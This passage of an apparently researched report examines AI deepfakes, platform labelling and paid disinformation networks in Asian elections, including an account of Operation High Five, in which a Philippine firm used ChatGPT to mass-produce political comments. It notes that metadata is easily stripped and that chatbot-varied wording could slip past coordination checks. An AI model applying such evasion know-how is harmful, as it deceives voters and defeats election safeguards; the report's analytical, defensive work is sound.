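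The figure of 57 fact-checks reflects the fact-checkers' capacity as much as the number of falsehoods. It works out to roughly two every three days over a national campaign of about three months. Two newsrooms with limited staff might have published that many whether there were 100 false posts or 10,000. Comelec sent Meta 23 times as many removal requests in the same campaign. Not all of those posts were disinformation, but the gap suggests that the fact-checkers saw only a small part of the problem.

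The second number is large, but the monitors mostly watched accounts where anonymous fakes are rare. Of the 2,305 accounts they followed, 1,965 (85 percent) belonged to candidates and parties, 168 to influencers, and the rest to state institutions, news outlets and civil society groups. About 73 percent of the candidates' posts amounted to appeals for votes. Someone spreading a forged confession would be more likely to use an unofficial page, such as the one that posted the avatar endorsing Apollo Quiboloy.

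The monitors were also poorly equipped to spot AI. The mission lists two verification tools, Google Lens and TinEye, which search the internet for earlier copies of an image. They work well for catching old photos with new captions. They can also reveal a stock avatar that other people have used, which is how fact-checkers identified Quiboloy's supposed supporter as one. But a newly generated image usually has no earlier copy to find.

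The posts also start late, on 28 March, more than six weeks into the national campaign and 17 days after police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte. Gonzales and Chua found several fakes that used the arrest, including a made-up statement attributed to the basketball player LeBron James. The monitors would have missed anything that circulated only in the first days after the arrest.

The mission gave three reasons for its finding:

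- Comelec took a tough stance and worked with 24 organisations, including government agencies, civil society groups and technology companies, to find and remove harmful content.
- Meta introduced an AI model to detect breaches of its rules and paid its fact-checking partners to look at more posts.
- Many people, including journalists and politicians, had a loose idea of what disinformation is, so they thought there was more of it than there was.

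The first two are possible causes of a low level of disinformation, and the third explains why people thought the level was high. The mission tested none of them. Its figures would look much the same if Comelec had done nothing and makers of falsehoods had kept away from candidates' official pages. It is plausible that Meta's quick removals helped, but the mission had no similar election without Comelec's work to compare with.

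The mission's finding was also easier to reach because it treated red-tagging, which it found persisted online, as a separate problem from disinformation. But the AI videos that showed France Castro among armed insurgents were disinformation by any ordinary definition. It would be fairer to conclude that the mission found little disinformation from the candidates it watched and did not measure how much reached voters from other sources.

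### Reach and exposure

Views are the easiest measure of influence to obtain. The Indian deepfakes that journalists wrote about most, in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Modi, drew more than half a million views, according to Dhanuraj and colleagues. Modi's 37 Instagram reels in April and May 2024 averaged 27 million views each, about 50 times as many.

One reason is that spreading content was harder than making it. *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (Garimella, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) examined hundreds of private groups in one Indian village. National politics featured heavily in the 604 most-forwarded items, and the messages overwhelmingly supported one side. Garimella argues that the BJP's established network for spreading material on WhatsApp mattered more than AI did. A party with thousands of volunteers in chat groups doesn't need deepfakes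 to reach voters, and few people may see even a brilliant deepfake from an opponent that lacks such a network.

*Generative Propaganda* found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because deception could bring legal trouble or hurt their reputations. Labelling rules may therefore not be why campaigns were open about using AI. Some would have been open anyway, as Imran Khan's party was in Pakistan.

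Views don't measure influence, and campaigns can fake them. The EU Election Observation Mission found four Philippine candidates whose Facebook pages each gained more than a million followers in 44 days without campaign activity to explain it. The average impressions on a council candidate's posts rose from 122 to about ten times as many afterwards. Some of that attention may have come from real voters, but nobody knows how much.

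In a survey by Social & Media Matters, an Indian digital rights group, almost 80 percent of first-time voters said they had encountered misinformation, and 37.1 percent said it had directly affected them, according to Dhanuraj and colleagues. In another survey, by the consulting firm 23 Watts, 80 percent of respondents aged 25 or under in and around Delhi said disinformation had changed their perceptions.

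These surveys provide little evidence about AI because they asked about misinformation in general. Newspapers had also reported the first-time voter survey by January 2024, three months before voting began. People's reports of their own exposure are also unreliable, since they may remember seeing a famous deepfake they only read about, and they won't report one that fooled them.

British researchers partly corrected the first of these errors in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024). They asked people whether they had seen particular political deepfakes, including some the researchers had invented, and subtracted the share who "remembered" the invented ones. If 30 percent of respondents said they had seen a real deepfake and 20 percent said the same of an invented one, true recall would be about 10 percent. An Asian election body could cheaply add such questions to a post-election survey. Subtraction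 can't correct the second error, because people who took a fake for real footage still won't report it.

### Effects on votes

None of these studies estimates how many votes a deepfake changed. Dhanuraj and colleagues write that there was "no hard evidence" of the impact of misinformation on Indian voters, but their paper is based on desk research and interviews with six specialists, so it could not have detected even a large effect. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* summarises earlier research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about one candidate.

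A national effect from the film-star videos would be hard to detect. If half a million different people had watched them and 1 percent had changed their vote, that would be 5,000 votes among the 642 million people who voted, or an average of about nine in each of the 543 parliamentary constituencies. Ordinary polling errors are many times larger.

A fake aimed at a local race could matter far more with fewer viewers. If 20,000 voters in one constituency saw a fake video on polling day of a candidate withdrawing, and 5 percent abandoned that candidate, the candidate would lose 1,000 votes. A low national average can therefore hide the cases that matter most. The fake withdrawal videos in Bangladesh targeted this kind of race, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many votes the candidates lost because of them.

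India's staggered voting gives researchers one way to measure a fake video's effect on votes. The country voted on seven days between 19 April and 1 June 2024, and the fake Ranveer Singh video was circulating by 18 April. People who voted on the first day had hardly any time to see it, while those who voted in late May had weeks. Researchers could compare how the opposition's vote changed between 2019 and 2024 in early and late constituencies. The main weakness is that the election commission doesn't choose the order of voting at random, and late voters would also have seen other campaign news. The method would work better with a fake that appeared midway through the voting and targeted one state whose constituencies voted on different days.

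### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can also do harm when nobody believes them, because a politician who appears in a genuine damaging recording can now say that AI made it. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Counts of deepfakes leave out these cases, since the recordings are real.

Some Indian politicians wanted to prepare in advance to dismiss real footage as fake. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI video company, told Dhanuraj and colleagues that he received about 200 requests during the 2024 election. Many came from politicians who wanted their rivals' faces placed on sexually explicit images. One client asked for a low-quality fake of their own candidate, and Jadoun refused. Gupta and Mathews explain that such a video would help discredit any real damaging footage that emerged later. The client probably wanted low quality so that fact-checkers would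 quickly expose the clip and the party could then claim that somebody was faking its candidate.

Heavy publicity about deepfakes makes that defence more believable. When fakes are rare, too much suspicion can mislead voters more than too little. If 100 damaging recordings circulate and two are fake, a voter who believes all of them is wrong twice. A voter who dismisses 20 of them at random will reject about 20 real recordings and still believe one or two fakes, making about 21 errors. If half the recordings were fake, the two voters would be wrong equally often.

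The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's published reports identified authentic recordings as well as synthetic ones, which gave voters a way to check a politician's denial. But the unit's tools were weakest on audio, the format of many damaging recordings. Pratik Sinha of the fact-checking site Alt News told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in the story that BusinessWorld republished, that platforms had put money into debunking deepfakes when hardly any deepfake videos were spreading misinformation. He thought they should have studied the market better, since voters are more likely to believe a real clip with a false label than a deepfake of a dead leader.

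## Whether labels reach voters and change what they believe

AI produced only a small share of election falsehoods, and a label on those may never reach voters or may not change what they believe. The example in the opening section was based on the assumption that a label protects one viewer in four, but recent audits and experiments allow a better estimate.

### Three kinds of label

A maker's disclaimer is text or speech that a campaign puts in the picture or sound itself, as the Philippine, Indian and South Korean rules require. A platform label is a notice that a service such as Instagram shows with a post because the uploader declared the use of AI or the platform detected it.

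Provenance data is a hidden record of a file's origin that an AI tool adds when it makes the file. Most of it is metadata, stored in the file alongside the image. The main industry standard is C2PA, and its records are called Content Credentials. Some tools also add an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which is a pattern in the pixels that software can read.

| What someone does with the clip | Maker's disclaimer | Platform label | Metadata | Invisible watermark |
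|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads it and uploads it elsewhere | Survives | Lost, unless the new platform adds one | Often lost | Often survives |
| Crops it | Lost if it sits at the edge | Lost | Often lost | May survive |
| Records it from a screen | Survives | Survives only if it is in the frame | Lost | Uncertain |
| Forwards the file on WhatsApp or KakaoTalk | Survives | Lost | Probably lost | Uncertain |

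Saving a video in an ordinary way can strip its metadata. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that a video from OpenAI's Sora tool kept its Content Credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved with a right-click and "Save as". Indicator, a publication about online deception, lost the metadata by saving a video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform.

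Platforms also remove the data themselves. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded one Sora video to eight platforms, and none of them kept the Content Credentials, according to the text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it.

Invisible watermarks last longer. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files to four platforms and downloaded them again. Most provenance signals had gone, but Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still recognise files that carried their marks. A surviving watermark helps a voter only if the platform looks for it and displays a notice.

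None of these tests covered WhatsApp or KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. WhatsApp normally compresses the photos and videos people send, which probably strips the metadata. A forwarded link still leads to the original post, where the label appears. But when parties send images through chat groups, as many Indian parties do, the disclaimer in the picture is the only label likely to reach voters. Election bodies therefore chose the label most likely to survive sharing, but it works only if the maker is honest.

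### How often platforms label AI content

In October 2025 Indicator published 516 AI posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 (33 percent). Google and Meta often missed content from their own tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues used 17 files from ten tools, and 15 carried signals that a platform could have read.

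| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram's jump probably reflects real progress, but the two tests used different tools and the later one was small. Instagram shows only about 60 percent of its AI labels directly, and viewers have to open the post's description to find the rest. If that share applied to the test files, someone scrolling past would have seen a label on about half of them.

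Some labels don't appear because companies use different formats. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, said that Meta's AI tool marks its images with IPTC metadata. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

The upload tests overstate how well the platforms label deceptive content, because the auditors left the signals in place and a deceiver would try to remove them. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined what ordinary users had posted. They searched for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, checked 400 of the posts by hand and identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 (33 percent) had a label. Deepfakes found through AI keywords such as "madewithai" had labels much more often, probably because people who announce their use of AI are also willing to declare it to the platform.

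The 33 percent figure is close to the 30 percent in the Bangladeshi sample from January 2026, although that sample wasn't limited to deepfakes. The 33 percent may also be an improvement on mid-2025, when the research group AI Forensics found only 13 AI posts among Instagram's top search results, three of which had labels (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025).

Platforms' own rules don't match the election rules. In August 2026, Instagram required uploaders to declare realistic AI video and audio but not images, and X required no declaration. Under those rules, a candidate could post an AI-made poster on Instagram without declaring it, even though the Philippine guidelines of 2025 required a disclaimer on it. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) found that in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, platforms reported removing or demoting synthetic media more often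 than labelling it. The database doesn't record every label, so the real balance may differ.

### Evidence that labels reduce belief

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images that had already circulated online. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. This means that roughly 56 percent of people who saw no label believed the claim more strongly than the average person who saw one. If the label had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

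The label had a small effect on belief and made almost no difference to whether people said they would share the post, so someone who doubts a clip may still forward it.

German Instagram users responded more strongly to labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, 2026) showed 877 of them twelve mostly political posts, six of which used AI images. Labels lowered users' belief that the pictured events were real by about 0.27 standard deviations.

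Labels can also help people remember what was real. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants watched authentic videos and labelled deepfakes of President Joe Biden, then tried to recall which statements were real. The labels improved recall, especially among people who disliked Biden. This is encouraging for elections, because people who already dislike a candidate are probably the quickest to believe a fake confession.

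### When people know a confession is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments using forged confessions. Americans in the second experiment watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local official, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A comparison group saw a version in which noise covered the incriminating words.

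| What participants saw | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 32 of 37 (86%) |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Confession hidden by noise | 5 of 48 (10%) |

The warning removed about half of the video's influence. People who missed or disbelieved the warning don't fully account for the rest. Of the 47 people who had read either this warning or a general one about deepfakes and said the video was fake, 21 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment gave a similar result with British participants and an invented vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. The share who believed the confession because of the video fell from 88 to 56 percent.

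The groups were small and the people in the videos were fictional. Participants may have treated the video as part of a story, as a cinema audience can judge a character guilty while knowing that the film is invented. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Voters also know things about real candidates, which may make a fake easier to reject.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. In the deepfake, a woman on a podcast accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still gave higher ratings than people who had not seen the video. Warning viewers and also telling them that the witness had fraud convictions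 only roughly halved the video's effect.

One explanation is that people dislike having an incomplete account of an event. After a warning, viewers know the accusation is unreliable but still don't know who drove the car, so they keep relying on the only answer they have.

Warnings can also make people discount real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely flagged an authentic confession as a deepfake, the share of participants who found the speaker guilty because of it fell from 90 to 66 percent. A corrupt candidate could therefore benefit from persuading a platform to label a genuine incriminating recording as a deepfake, even if the recording stayed online.

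### Labels on persuasive text

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points compared with no label. According to the journal version of the study, 92 percent of readers given a label believed it, so most had noticed it.

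The study was large enough to be informative, since within its margin of error a label could have reduced persuasion by at most 1.73 points, less than a fifth of the message's effect. But the arguments were factual, and the reasons for paying athletes are equally good or bad whoever wrote them. A forged confession persuades because viewers think it is real, so a label gives them more reason to change their minds. The result therefore applies better to AI-written campaign posts than to deepfakes.

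A large survey experiment in Britain, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), also tested labels on text. An AI label made readers rate a text as less accurate but had limited other effects.

### Side effects on true and unlabelled posts

Labels lower belief in true claims as well. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a test in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 posts as true or false. Half of the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, each with equal numbers of true and false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" labels, and a third saw the same kind of labels with some deliberately misplaced.

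When labels were present, people rejected more of the false claims with AI images, but also more of the true ones, and they accepted more of the false claims with human-made pictures. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true from false. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut, taking claims with AI images as false and other claims as true.

Labels' effect on human-made pictures is a serious concern for Asian elections because most of the falsehoods that fact-checkers caught there were made without AI. If an Indian voter sees several posts labelled "AI-Generated" and then an old riot photo with a false caption, the missing label may make the photo more convincing.

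Other experiments point the same way:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people judging political news posts. Labels lowered belief in true posts, and labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.
- Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers doubted labelled headlines even when they were true or written by people, because they assumed AI had done all the work.
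- Lin and Zhang (2026) tested science posts on 433 people, and AI disclosure made the correct ones less credible. The journal's press release, *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), warned that labels might even amplify misinformation.

Most other studies found that labels reduced belief in falsehoods, so the warning about amplification is the least certain of these findings.

Pawelczyk and colleagues give the best measure of the gain in belief for unlabelled images, which was about a fifth of the loss for labelled ones. If a labelled fake loses five units of belief and each unlabelled fake gains one, five unlabelled fakes cancel the benefit of one labelled fake. Platforms must therefore label more than roughly one fake in six, or 17 percent, for the labels to do more good than harm. The 33 percent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found is above this threshold, but Instagram's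 14 percent in March 2026 was below it. The estimate assumes that the effect on unlabelled images stays the same size as labels become rarer, which nobody has tested.

General warnings have a different side effect, which is that they make people suspicious of everything. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 percent selected the deepfake and no other video, and nearly half selected more than one. An election body that only reminds voters that deepfakes exist may therefore increase the liar's dividend by making it easier to dismiss real footage as fake.

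### How many viewers a label might protect

The share of mistakes that labels corrected varied between these experiments. It was highest for Clark and Lewandowsky's warning, which changed the verdict of a little under half of those who would otherwise have found Carter guilty because of the video. It was lowest in the test with 24 posts, where people wrongly believed 17.9 percent of the false claims with unlabelled AI images and 15.1 percent of those with labelled ones, so the label corrected about one mistake in six.

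If platforms label a third of deepfakes, as they did in the sample of ordinary users' posts, labels would protect between 5 and 15 of every 100 viewers whom the deepfakes would otherwise fool. This estimate may be too high, because participants in experiments have little to look at besides the label. Spearing and colleagues, for example, showed their warning alone on a screen for at least five seconds.

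In a more natural test, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI image, with or without a label. Many people later misremembered where the picture came from, and labels did little to correct them. Labels on social media may also be tiny. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, 31 AI posts had a visible mark in the picture itself, and 14 of those had only a small Gemini symbol in a corner.

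### "AI-generated" or "false"

An "AI-generated" label describes how someone made a clip, while a "false" label is a judgement about its content. Three kinds of clip from earlier sections show why the difference matters.

| Clip | Label reading "AI-generated" | Label reading "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Satire, such as the video of Narendra Modi dancing | Accurate, but tells most viewers little | Misses the point, since the joke makes no factual claim |
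| A leader's real speech, translated with a cloned voice | Accurate, but may make listeners doubt words the leader did say | Wrong |
| A forged confession, such as the recording of Shen Po-yang admitting to kickbacks | Accurate, but doesn't tell listeners that the admission never happened | Accurate, and gives listeners the fact they need |

An "AI-generated" label is easier to apply than a "false" label. An honest campaign can add it, and software can sometimes detect when it is missing. Forgers won't label their own work "false", so somebody else has to check it, which takes time and can lead to mistakes or political favouritism. Requiring "false" labels would also give officials the power to rule on jokes.

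Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels on misleading images. "Manipulated" and "False" labels lowered belief by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for "AI-Generated", although the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. The labels also made people less willing to share the post. In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

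A platform that knows a confession is forged should therefore say both that it was made with AI and that the person did not say it, for example "Made with AI. Shen Po-yang did not say this." A better label for the translated speech would be "The speaker's own words, translated with AI." Both are only slightly longer than the labels in use.

### Would voters in Asia respond in the same way?

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and Germany. No published experiment appears to have tested labels on political deepfakes with Indian, Filipino, Taiwanese, Indonesian or Japanese participants.

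Two recent studies were done in Asia, but neither was about elections. In *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, adults in South Korea each watched one short, nonpolitical video with a human-made label, an AI label or no label. Chen, Lai and colleagues (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026) studied AI-made news and comments with 60 high school students in Henan, China. They split the students into three groups, about 20 in each if the groups were equal, so only a very large effect would have been clear.

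Labels reduced belief without eliminating it in several countries, for images and video, and for both invented and real events, so the same pattern probably holds in Asia's elections. People's tendency to fill a gap in what they know with the only story available is also unlikely to be specific to one culture.

The size of the effect is much less certain. A label in English is little help to a voter who can't read English. Voters also need to trust whoever applied the label, which may be difficult when a government or election body is a party to the dispute. The German participants had an average age of 31 and most had a degree, so they may have known more about AI than the typical voter in rural Bihar. A clip in a family chat group also comes with a relative's implied approval, which none of these experiments reproduced.

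Accents may matter too. Spearing and colleagues gave their fake witness a British accent in one version and an Indian accent in another. British participants found the Indian-accented version more convincing, possibly because they could hear flaws more easily in familiar speech. If so, voters might spot a bad voice clone more easily in their own dialect than in an unfamiliar one. But the dialect videos of Modi in Bihar suggest that better tools may have removed that advantage.

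Researchers in Dhaka or Manila could test this with the kind of fake that did the most obvious harm in Bangladesh, a deepfake of a candidate withdrawing. They could show voters a video of an invented candidate, randomly adding no label, "AI-generated", or "This candidate is still standing", and then ask whether the candidate was on the ballot. The last label might work much better than a warning on a forged confession, because it gives voters the correct answer.

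## Paid disinformation networks and the reach of the rules

AI labels can't help voters when the deception doesn't involve AI. Across Asia, paid disinformation operators post, comment and follow accounts under false names, and most of that work doesn't require AI-generated voices or faces. AI disclosure rules apply to these operators only when they use AI in a way the rules cover.

### How a paid campaign works

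For *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), the media researchers Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed 20 people in Metro Manila who had worked on political deception online. Some shared the passwords to their fake accounts. Ong and Cabañes found a business that advertising and public relations professionals ran as a sideline, rather than the digital sweatshops they had set out to find.

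| Role | Who does it | Task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Politician | Brings a problem, such as an election or a scandal | Pays the strategist |
| Strategist | Advertising or PR executive | Writes the plan and recruits the team | Consultancy income on top of a day job |
| Anonymous influencer | Owner of humour or inspirational pages with 50,000 to 2 million followers | Turns the plan into jokes, memes and hashtags | By project, with more for higher engagement |
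| Comment-account operator | Freelancer, or junior employee of a politician | Comments, likes and shares from fake profiles | Day rate for meeting a quota, or nothing extra for office staff |

The strategist reduces the client's problem to a few core messages, as an advertiser would for a household brand. After the influencers post, the comment accounts make the posts look popular. If this works, real supporters join in without pay, and newspapers may report the trend.

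Influencers in this chain can lie without being ordered to. Those on the same project earn different amounts depending on their likes and shares, and the best performer might also win the latest iPhone, so they compete for attention. Ong and Cabañes found that they did so by inventing enemies, declaring crises and using shocking language.

The client stays hidden partly because the strategist is the only link to the team. Many clients also prefer not to know the details. One strategist described a veteran politician who ran for president and left even the campaign's objectives to her. Strategists sold fake-account work to politicians under the name "digital support workers". Influencers also wanted secrecy, because followers desert anyone they suspect of being *bayaran*, a paid stooge.

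An investigator who identified a comment operator would therefore still be at least one step from the politician, and the operator might not know who had paid. People at each level also blamed someone else for the lies. Strategists said they told only half-truths, and influencers pointed to unnamed others or genuine fans.

Paid disinformation networks do most of their work between elections, when strategists build up a politician's image or defend it in a scandal, so rules that apply only during a campaign don't cover it. VERA Files' *Inside Guo Tok* described 45 TikTok accounts that, between May and December 2024, promoted Alice Guo, a politician facing human trafficking charges. The accounts posted identical captions and videos, which suggests coordination but doesn't prove that anyone paid for it. The last of these posts appeared weeks before the campaign for the May 2025 midterm election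 began.

According to a biographical note in a 2019 follow-up by Ong and Cabañes, their first study helped bring in the monitoring of social media campaigning at that year's Philippine election. The follow-up described four ways of organising fake news production and concluded that it was becoming more entrenched in politics, according to *Philippines' 'fake news' farms thrive due to politicians, industry players* (2019).

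By 2025 the networks were harder to find. People who spoke to the EU Election Observation Mission said troll farms had become decentralised and no longer relied on identical messages and hashtags. Some groups, such as "Die Hard Duterte Fans", seemed to mix trolling with sincere political views.

### Buzzers, chat groups and a comment team

Indonesia's buzzers do similar work. The Guardian reported in 2018 on a team of about 20 people who had supported the governor of Jakarta in the city's 2017 election. Each ran 11 social media accounts for about US$280 a month, and together they posted up to 2,400 tweets a day. At that rate, each tweet cost about eight cents in wages, so human-written posts were already cheap before chatbots could write them.

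Many of the people in India's largest network are party workers and volunteers, not paid operators. Sinha (2024), in *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy*, cites an investigation by the news site Rest of World, which reported that the ruling BJP ran at least 5 million WhatsApp groups and could spread information across the country "within 12 minutes". The groups range from the national level down to the voters of a single polling booth, and others are for farmers, doctors and women.

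Some of the WhatsApp groups hide their link to the BJP, and researchers call these surrogates. In Mandi, a town of about 26,000 people in Himachal Pradesh, one such group is about keeping the town clean, but one of its administrators is a BJP member. Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) explains how a research team compared 20 groups in the town around the January 2024 inauguration of the Ram temple in Ayodhya, which many people saw as the start of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's election campaign.

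| Type of group | Groups | Messages per group over four weeks | Daily messages in the week before | Daily messages during the inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly BJP | 10 | 366 | 124 | 234 |
| Surrogate | 5 | 618 | 129 | 255 |
| No party link | 5 | 284 | 62 | 72 |

The number of messages nearly doubled in the surrogate groups but rose by only 16 percent in the groups without a party link. Members of a surrogate group could easily have mistaken the surge for their neighbours' own enthusiasm. WhatsApp does not mark groups as political, so they would have seen nothing on the screen to correct that impression.

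The sample is small, and the journalist who collected it could find no party groups in the town except the BJP's. The researchers did not have time to check how many of the messages were false. Their data therefore show hidden political organisation, which may or may not have spread disinformation.

In South Korea, online commenters were allegedly paid with a qualification. Days before the June 2025 presidential vote, the investigative outlet Newstapa reported that Rhee Park School, a conservative history-education group, had allegedly run a comment team called Jasongun, which the Asia Business Daily article *Democratic Party* translates as "Freedom Finger Army Saving the Nation with Comments". The team reportedly supported the conservative candidate, Kim Moon-soo, and attacked Lee Jae-myung in comments on news articles.

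The group also certified instructors for after-school programmes. Blue Roof Politics explains that a certificate would let commenters work in such programmes at elementary schools. The Korea Times' *Far-right group tied to govt-led after-school program sparks outrage* (2025) reports that the education ministry found the group had sent instructors to ten schools in Seoul. Kim and his party denied any connection with the group, and Kim called the claim "nonsense".

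Police raided the group's office, Bizhankook reported. On 12 November 2025 they referred its head, Son Hyo-sook, to prosecutors on suspicion of breaking the election act and the law on information networks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Election Comment Manipulation* (2025). Police could act under these older laws, but South Korea's AI rule would not have covered the comments even if a chatbot had written them all.

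South Korea had dealt with comment manipulation before. Hankook Ilbo's *From the National Intelligence Service and Druking to Livac School* (2025) traces it from the country's spy agency to a blogger known as Druking, whose group used automated software to manipulate online comments. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a two-year prison sentence for Kim Kyoung-soo, then governor of South Gyeongsang province, for conspiring with Druking. The offence was obstructing the business of internet portals, so prosecutors did not have to prove that any comment was false.

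### Operation High Five

The clearest case of a firm using AI for this work comes from the Philippines. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, linked a group of accounts to Comm&Sense Inc., a commercial marketing company there. OpenAI called the operation High Five, after its five TikTok channels and the emojis in its comments. The report did not name a client.

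The operators used ChatGPT in three stages:

1. They gave it social media posts about Philippine politics, especially about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and asked which themes would suit replies.
2. They asked for large batches of comments on each theme, in English or in Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English. Most comments had no more than ten words.
3. They had it write sales pitches and statistics about the operation, probably for the current client and for future ones.

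The comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte, whom some of them called "Princess Fiona", apparently after the ogre princess in the *Shrek* films. The five TikTok channels began posting in mid-February 2025, around the start of the national campaign. They all posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts then posted the comments underneath. These accounts had zero to ten followers, followed nobody and posted no videos.

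On Facebook, accounts, most of which had no friends, commented on news reports by mainstream outlets. The operators' prompts show that they wanted to flood the comment sections, but they fell far short. They generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN News post that received about 23,000 in all. Even 500 would have been about 2 percent of the total.

The operators produced at least thousands of comments. Those that OpenAI found had fewer than ten likes, replies or shares, and most had none. The TikTok channels had 6,000 to 12,000 followers each, and their videos had from under 100 to over a million views, but fake engagement may have inflated these numbers. OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category 2 operations are active on several platforms, but there is little sign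 that real people pass their content on.

The result fits what Ong and Cabañes found. ChatGPT did the work of comment operators and some of the strategist's work, but High Five had nobody like the anonymous influencers, who had spent years building an audience. Better chatbots write better comments, but they don't give an account followers to read its posts. One strategist told Ong and Cabañes that bots were "stupid and obvious and easily killed" and could not inspire engagement.

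AI probably saved little money either, since the Indonesian team's tweets had cost only about eight cents each. A bigger advantage is that a chatbot can word every comment differently. The Philippine technology department reported coordinated posts to Meta when they came from a foreign source or when mass messages were identical. High Five was a local operation, so a similar one that used a chatbot could avoid both triggers.

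Using ChatGPT also exposed the operators, because OpenAI could read their instructions and sales pitches. Investigators almost never see a human network so clearly. After OpenAI banned the accounts, the operators apparently tried several times to return. If they had run a model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen any of this.

The sales pitches suggest why a firm might run an operation that hardly any voters noticed. Thousands of supportive comments might impress a politician who doesn't check the engagement figures, so the firm could earn money without persuading any voters.

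OpenAI published its findings on 5 June 2025, according to Beltran's *Pro-Marcos Jnr Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse*. That was 24 days after the vote, too late to warn voters.

### Networks on TikTok and inflated follower counts

In April 2025, before the Philippine midterm elections, TikTok removed three covert networks aimed at Filipino users, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down 'covert influence networks' targeting Philippines midterm elections*. VERA Files' *À la carte influence operations* describes what each network did.

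| Accounts | Followers in total | Followers per account | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | Over 10,000 | About 80 | Repeated the same content for some candidates and against others |
| 36 | Nearly 19,000 | About 530 | Used invented people to amplify attacks on a politician |
| 29 | Just over 3,000 | About 100 | Used the Philippine flag as a profile picture while supporting or criticising politicians |

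The accounts with invented identities averaged more than six times as many followers as those that repeated the same content. This again suggests that a believable character matters more than the number of posts, although the followers may also have been fake.

The three networks contained only 189 accounts. *Over 1.1 M TikTok accounts blocked during polls* (Mateo, 2025) reports that between 24 March and 12 May, TikTok removed over 573,000 fake accounts and blocked another 550,000 spam accounts created in the Philippines. Many of the accounts TikTok removed or blocked probably had nothing to do with politics. The reports on the three networks do not name the operators or the politicians, or specify whether the content was AI-made.

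All three networks operated from within the Philippines, so measures against foreign interference would have missed them. The Boston Globe (2024) reported that most of the covert operations TikTok announced removing earlier that year also came from the country they targeted.

Some candidates may have bought popularity more directly. Four candidates each suddenly gained more than a million Facebook followers: a mayor, a councillor and a council candidate in Metro Manila, and a former mayor in Mindanao who was running again. Only the mayor and the councillor, both incumbents, won, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Poll observers from EU note socmed misuse, 'outdated' laws* (2025). Incumbents have many other advantages, so their wins don't show that the followers helped.

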